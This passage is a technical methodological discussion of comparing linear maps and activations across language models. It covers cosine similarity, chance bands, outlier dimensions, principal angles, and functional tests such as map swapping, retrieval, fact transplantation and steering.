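*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) measured the same $1/\sqrt d$ decline in the spread of cosines between standardised vectors. It concludes that beyond about 100 dimensions typical cosines are so close together that rankings based on them become unstable. This is a problem if real similarities shrink along with chance ones. But two vectors that keep a cosine of 0.1 as the dimension grows become easier to distinguish from unrelated pairs, because 0.1 is one standard deviation of chance cosines in 100 dimensions and 6.4 in 4,096.

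The largest of many chance cosines is well above the typical one. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the limiting distributions of both the angles between random directions and the extremes of those angles. A set of 1,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions has 499,500 pairs, and the most similar pair typically has a cosine of about 0.07, more than four times the standard deviation.

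Vectors from real models also use fewer dimensions than their space has. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the vectors each layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream concentrate in about 500–800 of its 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between adjacent layers' contributions on different words had a standard deviation of 0.033, the same as for random vectors in about 940 dimensions. The paper's cut-off for calling one layer a correction of the previous one, a cosine of −0.1, was therefore about 3 standard deviations from chance, whereas the formula for 4,096 dimensions would have put it at 6.4.

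### What a small cosine can mean

The figure of 0.04% measures how much of one map we could predict from the other. Suppose the maps have equal norms and each is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part. Their cosine is then the common part's share of the squared norm, so a cosine of 0.02 means that they share 2%. The predictable fraction is much smaller because 98% of the map used as the predictor is irrelevant to the other map.

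A cosine of 0.02 can come from agreement that is concentrated in a few directions or spread thinly across all of them. If all 4,096 singular values are equal, two maps that agree exactly on 82 directions and are unrelated on the rest have this cosine, as do two maps that agree very slightly everywhere. A researcher looking for one specific shared function would care a great deal about the first case and perhaps not at all about the second.

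Noise can also make a small cosine look less important than it is. If the noise ceiling is 0.03, a cosine of 0.02 is two thirds of what two fits of the same map would reach.

No single threshold defines a good score for every dataset. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* gradually adjusted random data to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains, checking throughout how well a decoder could read the experimental variables from the adjusted data. A Procrustes-based score of 0.5 was enough for good decoding with one set of recordings, but another set required more than 0.8.

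*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, by de Varda and colleagues, shows that a small effect can have strong statistical evidence. A full random rotation lowered the average correlation between matched individual activation axes only from 0.27 to 0.25, but the correlation fell in all 12 pairs of models, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 0.016 to 0.027.

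The native axes' correlation of 0.27 is only about 8% higher than the 0.25 that arbitrary axes get by the same procedure, so it doesn't show that axes in different models correspond well. An optimised rotation did far better than the native axes, so most of the structure that the models share doesn't lie along individual axes.

De Varda and colleagues also report a combined p-value below $10^{-60}$ for the decline, from testing whether the correlation fell steadily over 11 increasing amounts of rotation in each pair. This p-value overstates the evidence because neighbouring points on a smooth curve are not independent and every pair includes the same Pythia model. The agreement across 12 pairs is more convincing, and De Varda and colleagues call the gap small but extremely consistent. The study compares activation axes, not maps, so 0.02 is not an estimate of how similar two models' maps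 would be without alignment.

### How a few directions can make the score

A large cosine can be misleading too. Take two 1000 × 1000 maps, each with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.1. The squared norm of each is $100 + 999 \times 0.01 = 109.99$. If the maps share only their leading direction, meaning that both send the same input direction to the same output direction, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is about

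$$\frac{100}{109.99} \approx 0.91.$$

If the maps instead agree exactly on the 999 weak directions but send the leading input to opposite outputs, the cosine is $(-100 + 9.99)/109.99 \approx -0.82$. In both cases one direction outweighs the other 999, which the researcher could have seen from the effective rank of 1.2.

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, 0.91 is a fair summary, because the leading direction produces 91% of the squared length of the outputs. But it is misleading as evidence that the maps agree in general.

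For activations, CKA gives even more weight to high-variance directions than Procrustes similarity does, because it sums squared singular values, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes. Suppose two sets of activations share one direction of variance 100 and have 999 unrelated directions, each of variance 0.01. With many inputs, their Procrustes similarity is 0.91 and their CKA is 0.99999. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* also found that CKA is insensitive to differences in the smaller singular values.

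In language models, the dominant direction is often a single coordinate with very large values, known as an outlier or rogue dimension. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that two vectors with a large enough entry in the same position have a cosine close to 1, whatever their other entries are. For example, two 768-dimensional vectors that share an entry of 28 have a cosine of about 0.5 if their other 767 entries are unrelated and have variance 1. If the shared entry is 100, the cosine is 0.93.

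*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that such dimensions in several language models respond strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two words in first position was above 0.99. De Varda and colleagues left the first token out of their averages because its huge norm inflated their results.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. One or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance where middle layers had such large values, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds of components to explain that much.

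For least-squares maps, an outlier coordinate in the output can dominate the cosine, while one in the input barely affects it. Multiplying an output coordinate by 100 multiplies the matching row of the map by 100 and the row's squared norm by 10,000. Multiplying an input coordinate by 100 divides the matching column by 100, because the map has to undo the stretch. Weighting by the input covariance restores the input outlier's influence but does not reduce the output outlier's.

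### Looking past the leading directions

One remedy is to delete the outlier and recompute the cosine. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in different languages and found that outlier dimensions substantially inflated the cosines in two Gemma models. It set those dimensions to zero in all its cosine comparisons for Gemma. When comparing maps, one has to delete the outlier in each model's own coordinates, before any rotation spreads it across all the axes, and then refit the rotation on the remaining dimensions. The chance band also needs recomputing, because deleting a dominant direction raises the effective rank and usually narrows a one-ended band.

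Deleting the outliers may remove something the models need. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether outliers arise because the residual stream serves too many functions. It gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a channel reserved for their answer. The outlier formed again in that channel during training, and a sparsity penalty on the channel made it stronger. The paper presents this as evidence that outliers have a function. When Murphy and Brostow removed the ten largest outlier directions from their language models, the results got slightly worse, so those directions can't have been the main reason their rotation worked. It is best to report the cosine both with and without the outliers.

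A less destructive method is to split the cosine by singular value. Write the first map, after alignment, as $\sum_k a_k u_k v_k^\top$, where $a_k$ are its singular values and $v_k$ and $u_k$ the matching input and output directions. The cosine is then a sum with one term per direction:

$$\cos = \sum_k \frac{a_k\, u_k^\top W_B\, v_k}{\|W_A\|_F\,\|W_B\|_F}.$$

Summing the terms over directions 1–10, 11–100 and the rest gives each block's contribution to the cosine. In the example above, the leading direction contributes 0.91 and the other 999 contribute almost nothing. A small contribution can mean that the two maps disagree in that block or that the block contains little of their norm, so it helps to compute a separate cosine for each block. In the example, these cosines are 1 for the leading direction and about 0 for the rest. Block boundaries should fall at gaps in the singular values,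 because directions with nearly equal singular values can swap ranks between the two maps. Each block also needs its own chance band.

The third approach compares subspaces and ignores the maps' singular values. After alignment, the leading $k$ output directions of each map form the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$. The singular values of $U_A^\top U_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces (*The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification*, 2015). The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If all the angles are zero, the subspaces are identical. The same calculation for the input directions uses the $v_k$.

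The chance level depends strongly on $k$. For two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, even the smallest angle is about 85 degrees. Large subspaces overlap much more. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) shows that when random subspaces have half the dimensions of the full space, the angles between them are spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, so two random 500-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space would have about 56 angles below 10 degrees.

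Principal angles don't show which input goes to which output. A map that keeps a plane fixed and a map that turns it by 90 degrees have the same input and output subspaces, so the principal angles between those subspaces are all zero, even though the cosine between the maps is zero. The angles can therefore supplement the cosine but not replace it.

### The dispute over cosine similarity in embeddings

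*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) made a related problem widely known. It studies matrix factorisation, a method behind many recommender systems, which gives every user and every item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Multiplying the first coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves these dot products unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

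The penalty determines whether training fixes the scale. If it applies to the product of the two matrices, every rescaling is equally good. In one extreme case, Steck and colleagues show that a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, which leaves cosines unchanged, but they note that this solution needn't be the most meaningful. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

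Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training objective causes the problem. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling is no longer allowed because it would change the lengths. Normalising after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already distorted the angles. Bouhsine concedes that the original criticism holds for recommenders trained on plain dot products and for deep networks whose layers rescale activations in opaque ways.

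The proof of the main claim assumes that a rescaling can preserve an item's length only if the item has no weight on the rescaled axes, when in fact a stretch along one axis can compensate for a shrinkage along another. For example, the items $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ leaves both lengths at 1 and changes the cosine to 0.5. The claim does hold when the items are varied enough, which in $k$ dimensions means that $k$ of them have linearly independent lists of squared coordinates. Large collections of embeddings will usually meet that condition.

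*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* draws a more radical conclusion from Steck and colleagues' work and recommends quantities that stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates. If each end of a map may undergo its own invertible change, any map can become any other map of the same rank, so rank is the only property left to compare. Comparing anything more requires a reason to trust lengths and angles, such as the normalisation that language models apply to the residual stream.

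The original critique applies directly to maps learned as a product of two thin matrices, $W = UV^\top$, a common way to limit the rank. Cosines between the $U$ factors of two such maps can be arbitrary, but $W$ stays the same however the scale is divided between $U$ and $V$, so cosines should be computed between the products $W$.

Later work has looked for signs that cosine is unreliable on particular data. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes checking how unevenly an encoder's vectors are spread before trusting their cosines. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) studied how three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent personas in conversation, and found information that linear probes could read but cosine similarity missed. It recommends comparing how well cosine performs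 in the full space, in the probes' subspace, and in a subspace of the same size spanned by leading principal components. If cosine does well only in the probes' subspace, the information lies outside the directions of greatest variance. Two maps could likewise agree on a small, important subspace and still have a low overall cosine. Such a subspace has to be chosen on separate data, or the search will inflate the cosine, as fitting a rotation does.

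### Five pairs of maps

The next table gives calculated values for 1000 × 1000 maps with no estimation noise and perfectly estimated rotations. In the first four rows, the maps run from a third model C into A and into B, so only the output end needs a rotation. In the last row, each map is within a single model, and the same rotation acts at both ends.

| Pair of maps | Raw | Rotation-aligned | Best-fit | 95% chance band | Verdict |
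|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same Gaussian map in rotated coordinates | about 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | ±0.003 | Same map |
| Unrelated Gaussian maps | about 0 | about 0 | 0.75 | ±0.002 | No relation |
| Gaussian maps with a true cosine of 0.5 | about 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | ±0.002 | Partly shared |
| One singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.1, sharing only the leading direction | about 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | ±0.06 | One shared direction |
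| Identity plus unrelated deviations | 0.80 | 0.80 | about 1 | 0.7996 to 0.8004 | Only the identity is shared |

The raw cosine is near zero in the first four rows, whether the maps are identical or unrelated. The best-fit cosine separates the second and third rows only slightly: a true cosine of 0.5 raises it from its chance level of 0.75 to 0.81. (The 0.81 is the average singular value of the product of two suitably scaled Gaussian matrices with that correlation, in the limit of many dimensions.)

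In the fourth row, the best-fit cosine is exactly 1 because both maps respond to C's directions with the same strengths, so some rotation of the outputs turns one into the other. The rotation estimated from the activations is different, and under it the maps agree on a single direction. The band is about 20 times wider than for Gaussian maps, but 0.91 is still far outside it, so only the split by singular value shows that the agreement is limited to one direction.

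The last row repeats the earlier example in 1,000 dimensions, using maps of the form $I + 0.5\,G$ that share only the identity. Its chance band uses the same random rotation at both ends, while its best-fit cosine allows a separate rotation at each end.

These cases are harder to tell apart in real data. If the first pair had a noise ceiling of 0.6 and a rotation accuracy of 0.9, its aligned cosine would be about 0.54, close to the third pair's 0.50. Readers can distinguish the two pairs only if the researcher also reports the noise ceiling and rotation accuracy.

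### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a comparison of two maps:

- the raw, rotation-aligned and best-fit cosines, and which ends needed a rotation;
- the chance band, the kind of random rotation behind it and the number of draws, with a separately refitted chance level for the best-fit cosine;
- the noise ceiling;
- the effective rank of each map and, where one rotation acts at both ends, the size of the identity part;
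- the quality of the rotation: its error on held-out pairs, the agreement between fits on two halves of the data, and the number of dimensions that the pairs determine;
- the sample sizes for the maps and for the rotation, along with the layers, token positions and ridge penalty;
- the contribution of the leading directions, and the cosine without them.

In an invented example, one map runs from A to C and another from B to C, and every space has 4,096 dimensions. The raw cosine is 0.001, the rotation-aligned cosine is 0.31 and the chance band is ±0.0024. The best-fit cosine is 0.52, compared with 0.15 for refitted random draws. The noise ceiling is 0.62, the rotation accuracy is 0.85, and the effective ranks are 60 and 70. The ten leading directions contribute 0.24 of the 0.31, and without them the cosine is 0.11.

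The cosine of 0.31 is far outside the chance band. Dividing it by the ceiling gives 0.50, and dividing again by the rotation accuracy gives 0.59. The second correction is probably too large because the rotation is most accurate in the few strong directions that the maps favour, so the true cosine is likely between 0.50 and 0.59. Most of the agreement comes from ten directions. The remaining 0.11 is still well above chance, but a claim that the maps are broadly similar would rest on that figure rather than on 0.31.

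## Testing whether the shared structure works in the models

The rotation-aligned cosine compares two matrices without running either model. It weights each direction by its size in the matrices, whether or not the models use that direction. Two maps can therefore produce different behaviour despite a high cosine, or the same behaviour despite a low one.

Suppose two maps write to 100 directions with equal strength, and the model's later layers respond to only ten of them. If the maps agree on those ten and are unrelated on the other ninety, their cosine is 0.10, but swapping one for the other doesn't change the model's output. If they instead agree on the ninety and are unrelated on the ten, their cosine is 0.90, but the swap changes the output as much as swapping in an unrelated map would.

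For small differences there is a formula. Let $D$ be the difference between the two maps and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the inputs. Let $F$ be a matrix describing how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change of the state in each direction (statisticians call it the Fisher information). If $F$ is about the same for every input, swapping the maps moves the output probabilities by about

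$$\tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(F\, D\, \Sigma\, D^\top),$$

measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A large difference costs nothing if the inputs never vary along its input direction or the later layers ignore its output direction. A small difference can cost a lot if $F$ is large there. The data-weighted cosine takes account of $\Sigma$ but not of $F$.

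The weighting can substantially change results for real models. Murphy and Brostow compared language models by the similarities among their Jacobian-lens vectors, which record how a small change at one layer affects the score of each word. Weighting the vectors by the covariance of the hidden states raised the average CKA in late layers from 0.78 to 0.91. But when the intermediate layers' weights were redrawn at random, the covariance weighting lowered CKA from 0.57 to 0.54.

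Zhou and colleagues measured the error left after rotating English activations into the spaces of models of four other languages. At layer 8, the error's norm was 79–93% of the target activations' norm. If the source and target activations have equal norms, that corresponds to an overall cosine of only 0.57–0.69. Yet at each pair's best layer, the rotation found the right translation 92–99% of the time. Of the error's squared norm, 88–93% lay outside the target's ten leading directions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may not use the directions where the error lies. This is possible, but only a test inside the model can settle it, because a model can also amplify a direction along which its activations barely vary.

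### Putting one map in place of the other

The most direct test replaces one map with the other and measures how well the model predicts held-out text. Suppose $W_A$ and $W_B$ each predict the state at layer 20 from the state at layer 10, one in model A and one in model B. A researcher runs B up to layer 10, uses a map to jump to layer 20, and lets B's remaining layers finish. The loss needs measuring with five different states at layer 20:

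- the one B computes normally;
- the output of B's own map, $W_B$, which sets the ceiling;
- the output of A's map in B's coordinates, $R_{\text{out}} W_A R_{\text{in}}^\top$;
- the output of A's map after random rotations;
- B's average state, which carries no information about the text.

Each map needs its offset as well, so that all the outputs have the right average. The share of the ceiling that A's map recovers is

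$$\frac{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{A's map}}}{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{B's map}}},$$

where $L$ is the loss. If the average state gives a loss of 3.8, B's map 3.0 and A's map 3.1, A's map recovers $0.7/0.8 \approx 88\%$. For maps from A and B into a third model C, the researcher feeds A's activations through $W_{BC}\,Q$ and takes $W_{AC}$ as the ceiling.

If the aligned map uses one rotation for both its input and output, the random control must also use a single rotation for both. The control then keeps the identity part of A's map, so it may predict text fairly well just by copying the layer-10 state. The gap between the aligned map and this control measures what the rest of the map contributes.

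A random control can also do worse than giving the model no information, which makes the real map look better than it is. *LatentPort* (2026) gives an example with whole memory states rather than fitted maps. A 4-billion-parameter model reads a text and passes its internal memory to a 9-billion-parameter model, which continues without rereading the text. In one experiment, the correct memory lowered the loss by 1.19 nats (natural-log units) per token compared with memory from a different document, but by about 0.85 compared with no memory. The loss was 3.18 with the wrong memory and 2.84 with none.

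### Retrieval

Retrieval takes less compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the model. The researcher sends held-out inputs through a map and checks whether each output is closest to the correct vector among many candidates in the target space. When two maps are compared, the ceiling is the success rate of the target's own map, and a randomly rotated map should have a success rate close to one over the number of candidates.

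Squared error can rank the same maps in the opposite order, as Zhou and colleagues' translation lookups show. They tested the rotation, the unrestricted linear map (which was affine, meaning it included an offset), and a small neural network. The figures are averages over 36 language pairs at the final layer.

| Map | Right translation among test sentences | With training sentences added as candidates | Squared error | CKA |
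|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 | 0.760 |
| none | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 | 0.713 |

For every language pair, the affine map had lower squared error, while the rotation had better retrieval on the larger candidate pool. CKA was not useful for choosing between them. It was higher for the affine map, but rotating activations doesn't change CKA, so the rotation scored the same as no map at all.

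A map can lower its squared error by shrinking the coordinates it predicts poorly. Suppose a coordinate has variance 1 in both models and a correlation of $r$ between them. Least squares multiplies it by $r$, which gives an error of $1-r^2$. A rotation cannot shrink it, so the error is $2(1-r)$, which is never smaller than the least-squares error. At $r=0.5$, least squares has an error of 0.75 and the rotation has an error of 1. Uniform shrinking does not improve retrieval by cosine, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that uneven shrinking distorts the angles on which retrieval depends. Estimation noise may also contribute, since the affine map fits about 590,000 matrix entries using roughly 4,000 sentences.

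Retrieval rates depend on the candidates as well as on the map. Adding the training sentences to the candidates lowered the rotation's success by 11 points without changing the rotation. A map that separates sentences about different topics may fail when the candidates are paraphrases of one another, so the candidates should be similar enough to test the distinctions the researcher cares about.

### Swapping a fact from one model into another

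*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use another model's internal state in place of its own. A recipient model reads "The capital of Germany is" and normally answers "Berlin". The researchers take the donor model's state at the word "France", convert it to the recipient's coordinates, and replace the recipient's state at "Germany" with it. The transfer succeeds if the recipient answers "Paris".

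Their conversion consists of a rotation $R$ and one overall scale $s$:

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A), \qquad s = \frac{\|Z_B\|_F}{\|Z_A\|_F}.$$

Here $z_A$ is the donor's state, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average states, and $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ hold the centred states used for fitting. They tested 20 donor–recipient pairs drawn from 12 language models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, they kept only facts that both models could recall. They divided the facts by subject, so no subject appeared in both the fitting and test sets, and used a third set to choose the layers.

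The median success rate was 41%. The ceiling, measured by putting the recipient's own state at "France" into the "Germany" prompt, was 55%. It is probably low because the swap changes only one state, and the recipient's other states still carry information about Germany. The controls, which included random rotations and rotations fitted on shuffled pairs, never exceeded 2.2%.

For individual model pairs, the rotation reached 60–93% of the ceiling, with a median of 73%. Pairs from the same family did not consistently do better. The highest result came from a transfer between two Llama models, but four of the five lowest came from transfers within the Qwen family. Common ancestry therefore seems unlikely to explain the overall result.

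More flexible maps seldom helped. Ridge regression did significantly worse than the rotation in 11 of the 20 pairs and better in one. When Cheng and colleagues rescaled its output, it did worse in three pairs and better in four, so most of its disadvantage came from the length of the vectors. Changing only the rotation's scale, to the one with the least squared error, made it significantly worse in 13 pairs and better in none. That scale equals $s$ times the best-fit cosine between the two sets of activations, so it makes every vector shorter. The cosine between two maps doesn't depend on their scale, so it can't detect this kind of failure.

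The transferred information was concentrated in relatively few dimensions. A rotation between only the top 256 principal components of each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's success rate. Transferred states also recovered 18% of the facts that a recipient stored but failed to recall by itself, so the recipient's own state is a useful standard but not a strict upper limit.

### A more lenient measure of the same kind of swap

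Zhou and colleagues swapped country names from English into five other languages. Rotated states succeeded in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% for the receiving model's own states. These figures are higher than those in *Plato's Key* partly because the criterion is easier: a swap succeeds if it makes the donor's answer more probable, even if the model still gives its original answer. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the state at every layer from a starting layer to the last, and chose the starting layer that gave the best results. With a fixed starting layer, the English-to-German success rate for capitals was 80% instead of 85%.

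Zhou and colleagues tested how often a meaningless swap succeeds on this measure by swapping in random states that matched the source model's mean and covariance. The success rate depended on the kind of fact, and was not always the one half that one might expect.

| Fact, English to German | Own state | Rotated state | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| country's capital | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| country's continent | 88% | 53% | 5% |
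| author of a work | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| composer of a work | 75% | 79% | 64% |

The success rate for continents is 53%, which is above chance because it is ten times the control's rate. The rate for composers is higher, at 79%, but it comes from only 56 cases and its 95% interval overlaps with the control's.

The affine map failed this test, but the criterion partly hid the failure. The map made the swapped-in vector so large that the probabilities of both capitals rose, often more for the original capital than for the donor's. Counting only the donor's rise would make this look like a success. It is better to test whether the donor's answer gains more probability than the original one or, as in *Plato's Key*, whether the model actually gives the donor's answer.

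Zhou and colleagues' result is convincing because they fitted the rotation on different data, the ends of translated sentences, and applied it unchanged to country names in the middle of prompts.

These swaps test the rotation between two models' activations. They support the alignment step of a map comparison, but showing that two learned maps do the same job requires swapping the maps themselves.

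### Steering with rotated vectors

Murphy and Brostow's experiments come closer to testing maps. Stacking one model's Jacobian-lens vectors gives a matrix that predicts, to first order, how a change in the hidden state affects every word's score. Two models' matrices have the same words as outputs, so only their inputs need to be aligned by a rotation. Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation to the vectors of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, which avoids the inflated similarity that comes from fitting and testing on the same words.

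To test a vector, they added it to the receiving model's states and measured how the predictions changed. The vector for "dog" should make "dog" more likely and also have the right side effects, such as raising the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They computed the rank correlation between a transferred vector's side effects and those of the receiver's own vector. The late-layer scores given earlier, 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map, are averages of this correlation over 56 ordered pairs of language models. Rotations fitted on shuffled words produced no positive correlation.

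They repeated the test with a vision–language model that answers questions about photographs (Qwen3-VL), an image generator (SDXL), and image classifiers trained without text.

| Receiver and effect | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| language model ranks the target word first, middle layers | 95.5% | 91.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-VL names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
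| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| image classifier's score for the target class, from a language model | +3.10 | +3.68 | +13.5 |
| language model's score for the class name, from an image classifier | +3.11 | +3.66 | +15.7 |

Murphy and Brostow report that the rotation recovered 81–92% of the best linear map's effect across the language models, SDXL and the classifiers. The lowest figure is for SDXL on a larger set of objects. The rotation recovered 98% for video action classifiers, which also never saw text.

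A rotation can recover most of the best linear map's effect even when neither map transfers much. For the image classifiers, the rotation recovered 84–85% of the linear map's effect but only 20–23% of the effect of the receiver's own vector. About two thirds of the rise in the target class's score also appeared in closely related classes. The rotation evidently transfers something between language models and classifiers that have never seen text, but the result doesn't show that they treat a concept nearly the same way.

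A general linear map did better than the rotation on side effects, in SDXL and with the image classifiers. The two were about equal at making a language model produce the target word, and in late layers the rotation matched or beat the linear map in 49 of 56 pairs. Matching the side effects requires the right relation to thousands of other words, while roughly the right direction is enough to produce one word. In Qwen3-VL, the comparison depended on the strength of the push. The rotation scored slightly higher when each map used its own best strength, but when both used the linear map's best strength, the linear map scored 85% and the rotation 72%.

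Adjusting the rotation for each model's own covariance nearly closed the gap between language models, and it helped here too. It raised the rotation's score from 72% to 82% for Qwen3-VL at that same strength, and from 55% to 60% for SDXL.

### Chaining maps

If three models share a structure, mapping A to B and then B to C should give the same result as mapping A directly to C. The chained map $W_{BC} W_{AB}$ and the direct map $W_{AC}$ have the same input and output spaces, so their raw cosine is meaningful without alignment. The random control inserts a random rotation between the two chained maps, and the cosine between two direct maps fitted on separate data gives the ceiling.

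The three maps need testing on new texts. With fewer texts than dimensions, least-squares maps fitted on the same texts can send every fitted vector exactly to its partner. The chain then agrees with the direct map on those texts even if the models are unrelated. Rotations are less prone to this because they can't change lengths or angles, but they can still fit noise.

Chaining least-squares maps also shrinks their output. If each coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 between any two of the models, the direct map multiplies it by 0.8, while a chain through a third model multiplies it by $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The cosine between the direct map and the chain is still 1, but the chain's output is 20% shorter than the direct map's, which can matter when a model has to use that output. Chaining rotations avoids this problem because rotations preserve length.

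Cheng and colleagues found that chained rotations kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's success at transferring facts. A chain can only transfer what survives the middle model, so that model must also contain nearly everything the direct rotation transfers, in a compatible form. The chained and direct rotations may still differ substantially as matrices, in directions that don't affect factual recall.

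### How well similarity scores have predicted function

Researchers can also test a similarity measure by checking whether its scores predict differences in performance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* did this for activations in 2021. It chose the most accurate of a large set of networks as a reference, then measured how similar each other network was to it and how much their accuracies differed. A good measure should rank the networks in the same order as the accuracy differences do. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT, an early language model. The third measure, PWCCA, is a form of canonical correlation analysis.

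| What differed between the networks | Kind of accuracy | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random seed and layer | linear probes | 0.86–0.89 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.76–0.83 |
| random seed and number of deleted principal components | linear probes | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| fine-tuning seed | unfamiliar test sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | two stress tests | 0.07–0.24 | 0.12–0.23 | 0.03–0.20 |

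Procrustes distance was the most consistent, but every measure did poorly on the last row. Networks that looked equally similar on ordinary data could differ in how they handled antonyms or numbers. CKA was insensitive even to large changes. Its score didn't change by more than the difference between two random seeds until 97% of the principal components had been deleted, and by then a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%.

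These results don't validate the rotation-aligned cosine for maps. The study's Procrustes distance corresponds to a best-fit cosine between activations, with the rotation fitted and scored on the same data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's 2026 work on probes is more relevant. In it, the data-weighted cosine predicted probe performance almost perfectly, which is encouraging, but a probe is a map with a single output, and no later layers process that output.

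The same method would work for whole maps. A study would compute the cosine between the maps in each of many pairs and the loss from swapping one map for the other, then correlate the cosines with the losses. With 20 independent pairs, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. Pairs that share a model are not independent, so a study that includes them would need more than 20.

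### When the cosine and the functional test disagree

If the cosine is high but the swapped map works badly, the first thing to check is the loss with B's own map, which is the ceiling for the test. If that loss is also poor, the test can't show whether A's map works. The next things to check are the length and offset of the output, which the cosine doesn't measure and which are easy to correct. If the map still fails, the agreement is probably in directions that matter little to the model, and a cosine weighted by $\Sigma$ and $F$ should be lower than the plain one. A researcher can then report that the matrices are similar, but not that the models perform the same operation. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes such a case, in which decoder directions matched closely between two models but an autoencoder from one failed on the activations of the other.

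If the cosine is low but the swapped map works well, the test may be too easy. Later layers can sometimes compensate for a poor state, and retrieval is easy when the candidates are few and dissimilar. If the test is too easy, randomly rotated maps and maps for unrelated tasks would also score well. If those maps score poorly, the low cosine may come from noise in the fits, which the noise ceiling would show. Alternatively, the maps may share only the small part that the model uses.

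To test the last possibility, the researcher uses separate data to choose a few directions that account for the effect. Keeping only those directions in A's map should preserve most of its performance in B, and removing them should destroy it. If both happen, the two maps share what B needs for the task, even though most of their entries differ. The result applies only to that task, because two maps that are interchangeable for recalling capitals may differ in the directions another task depends on.
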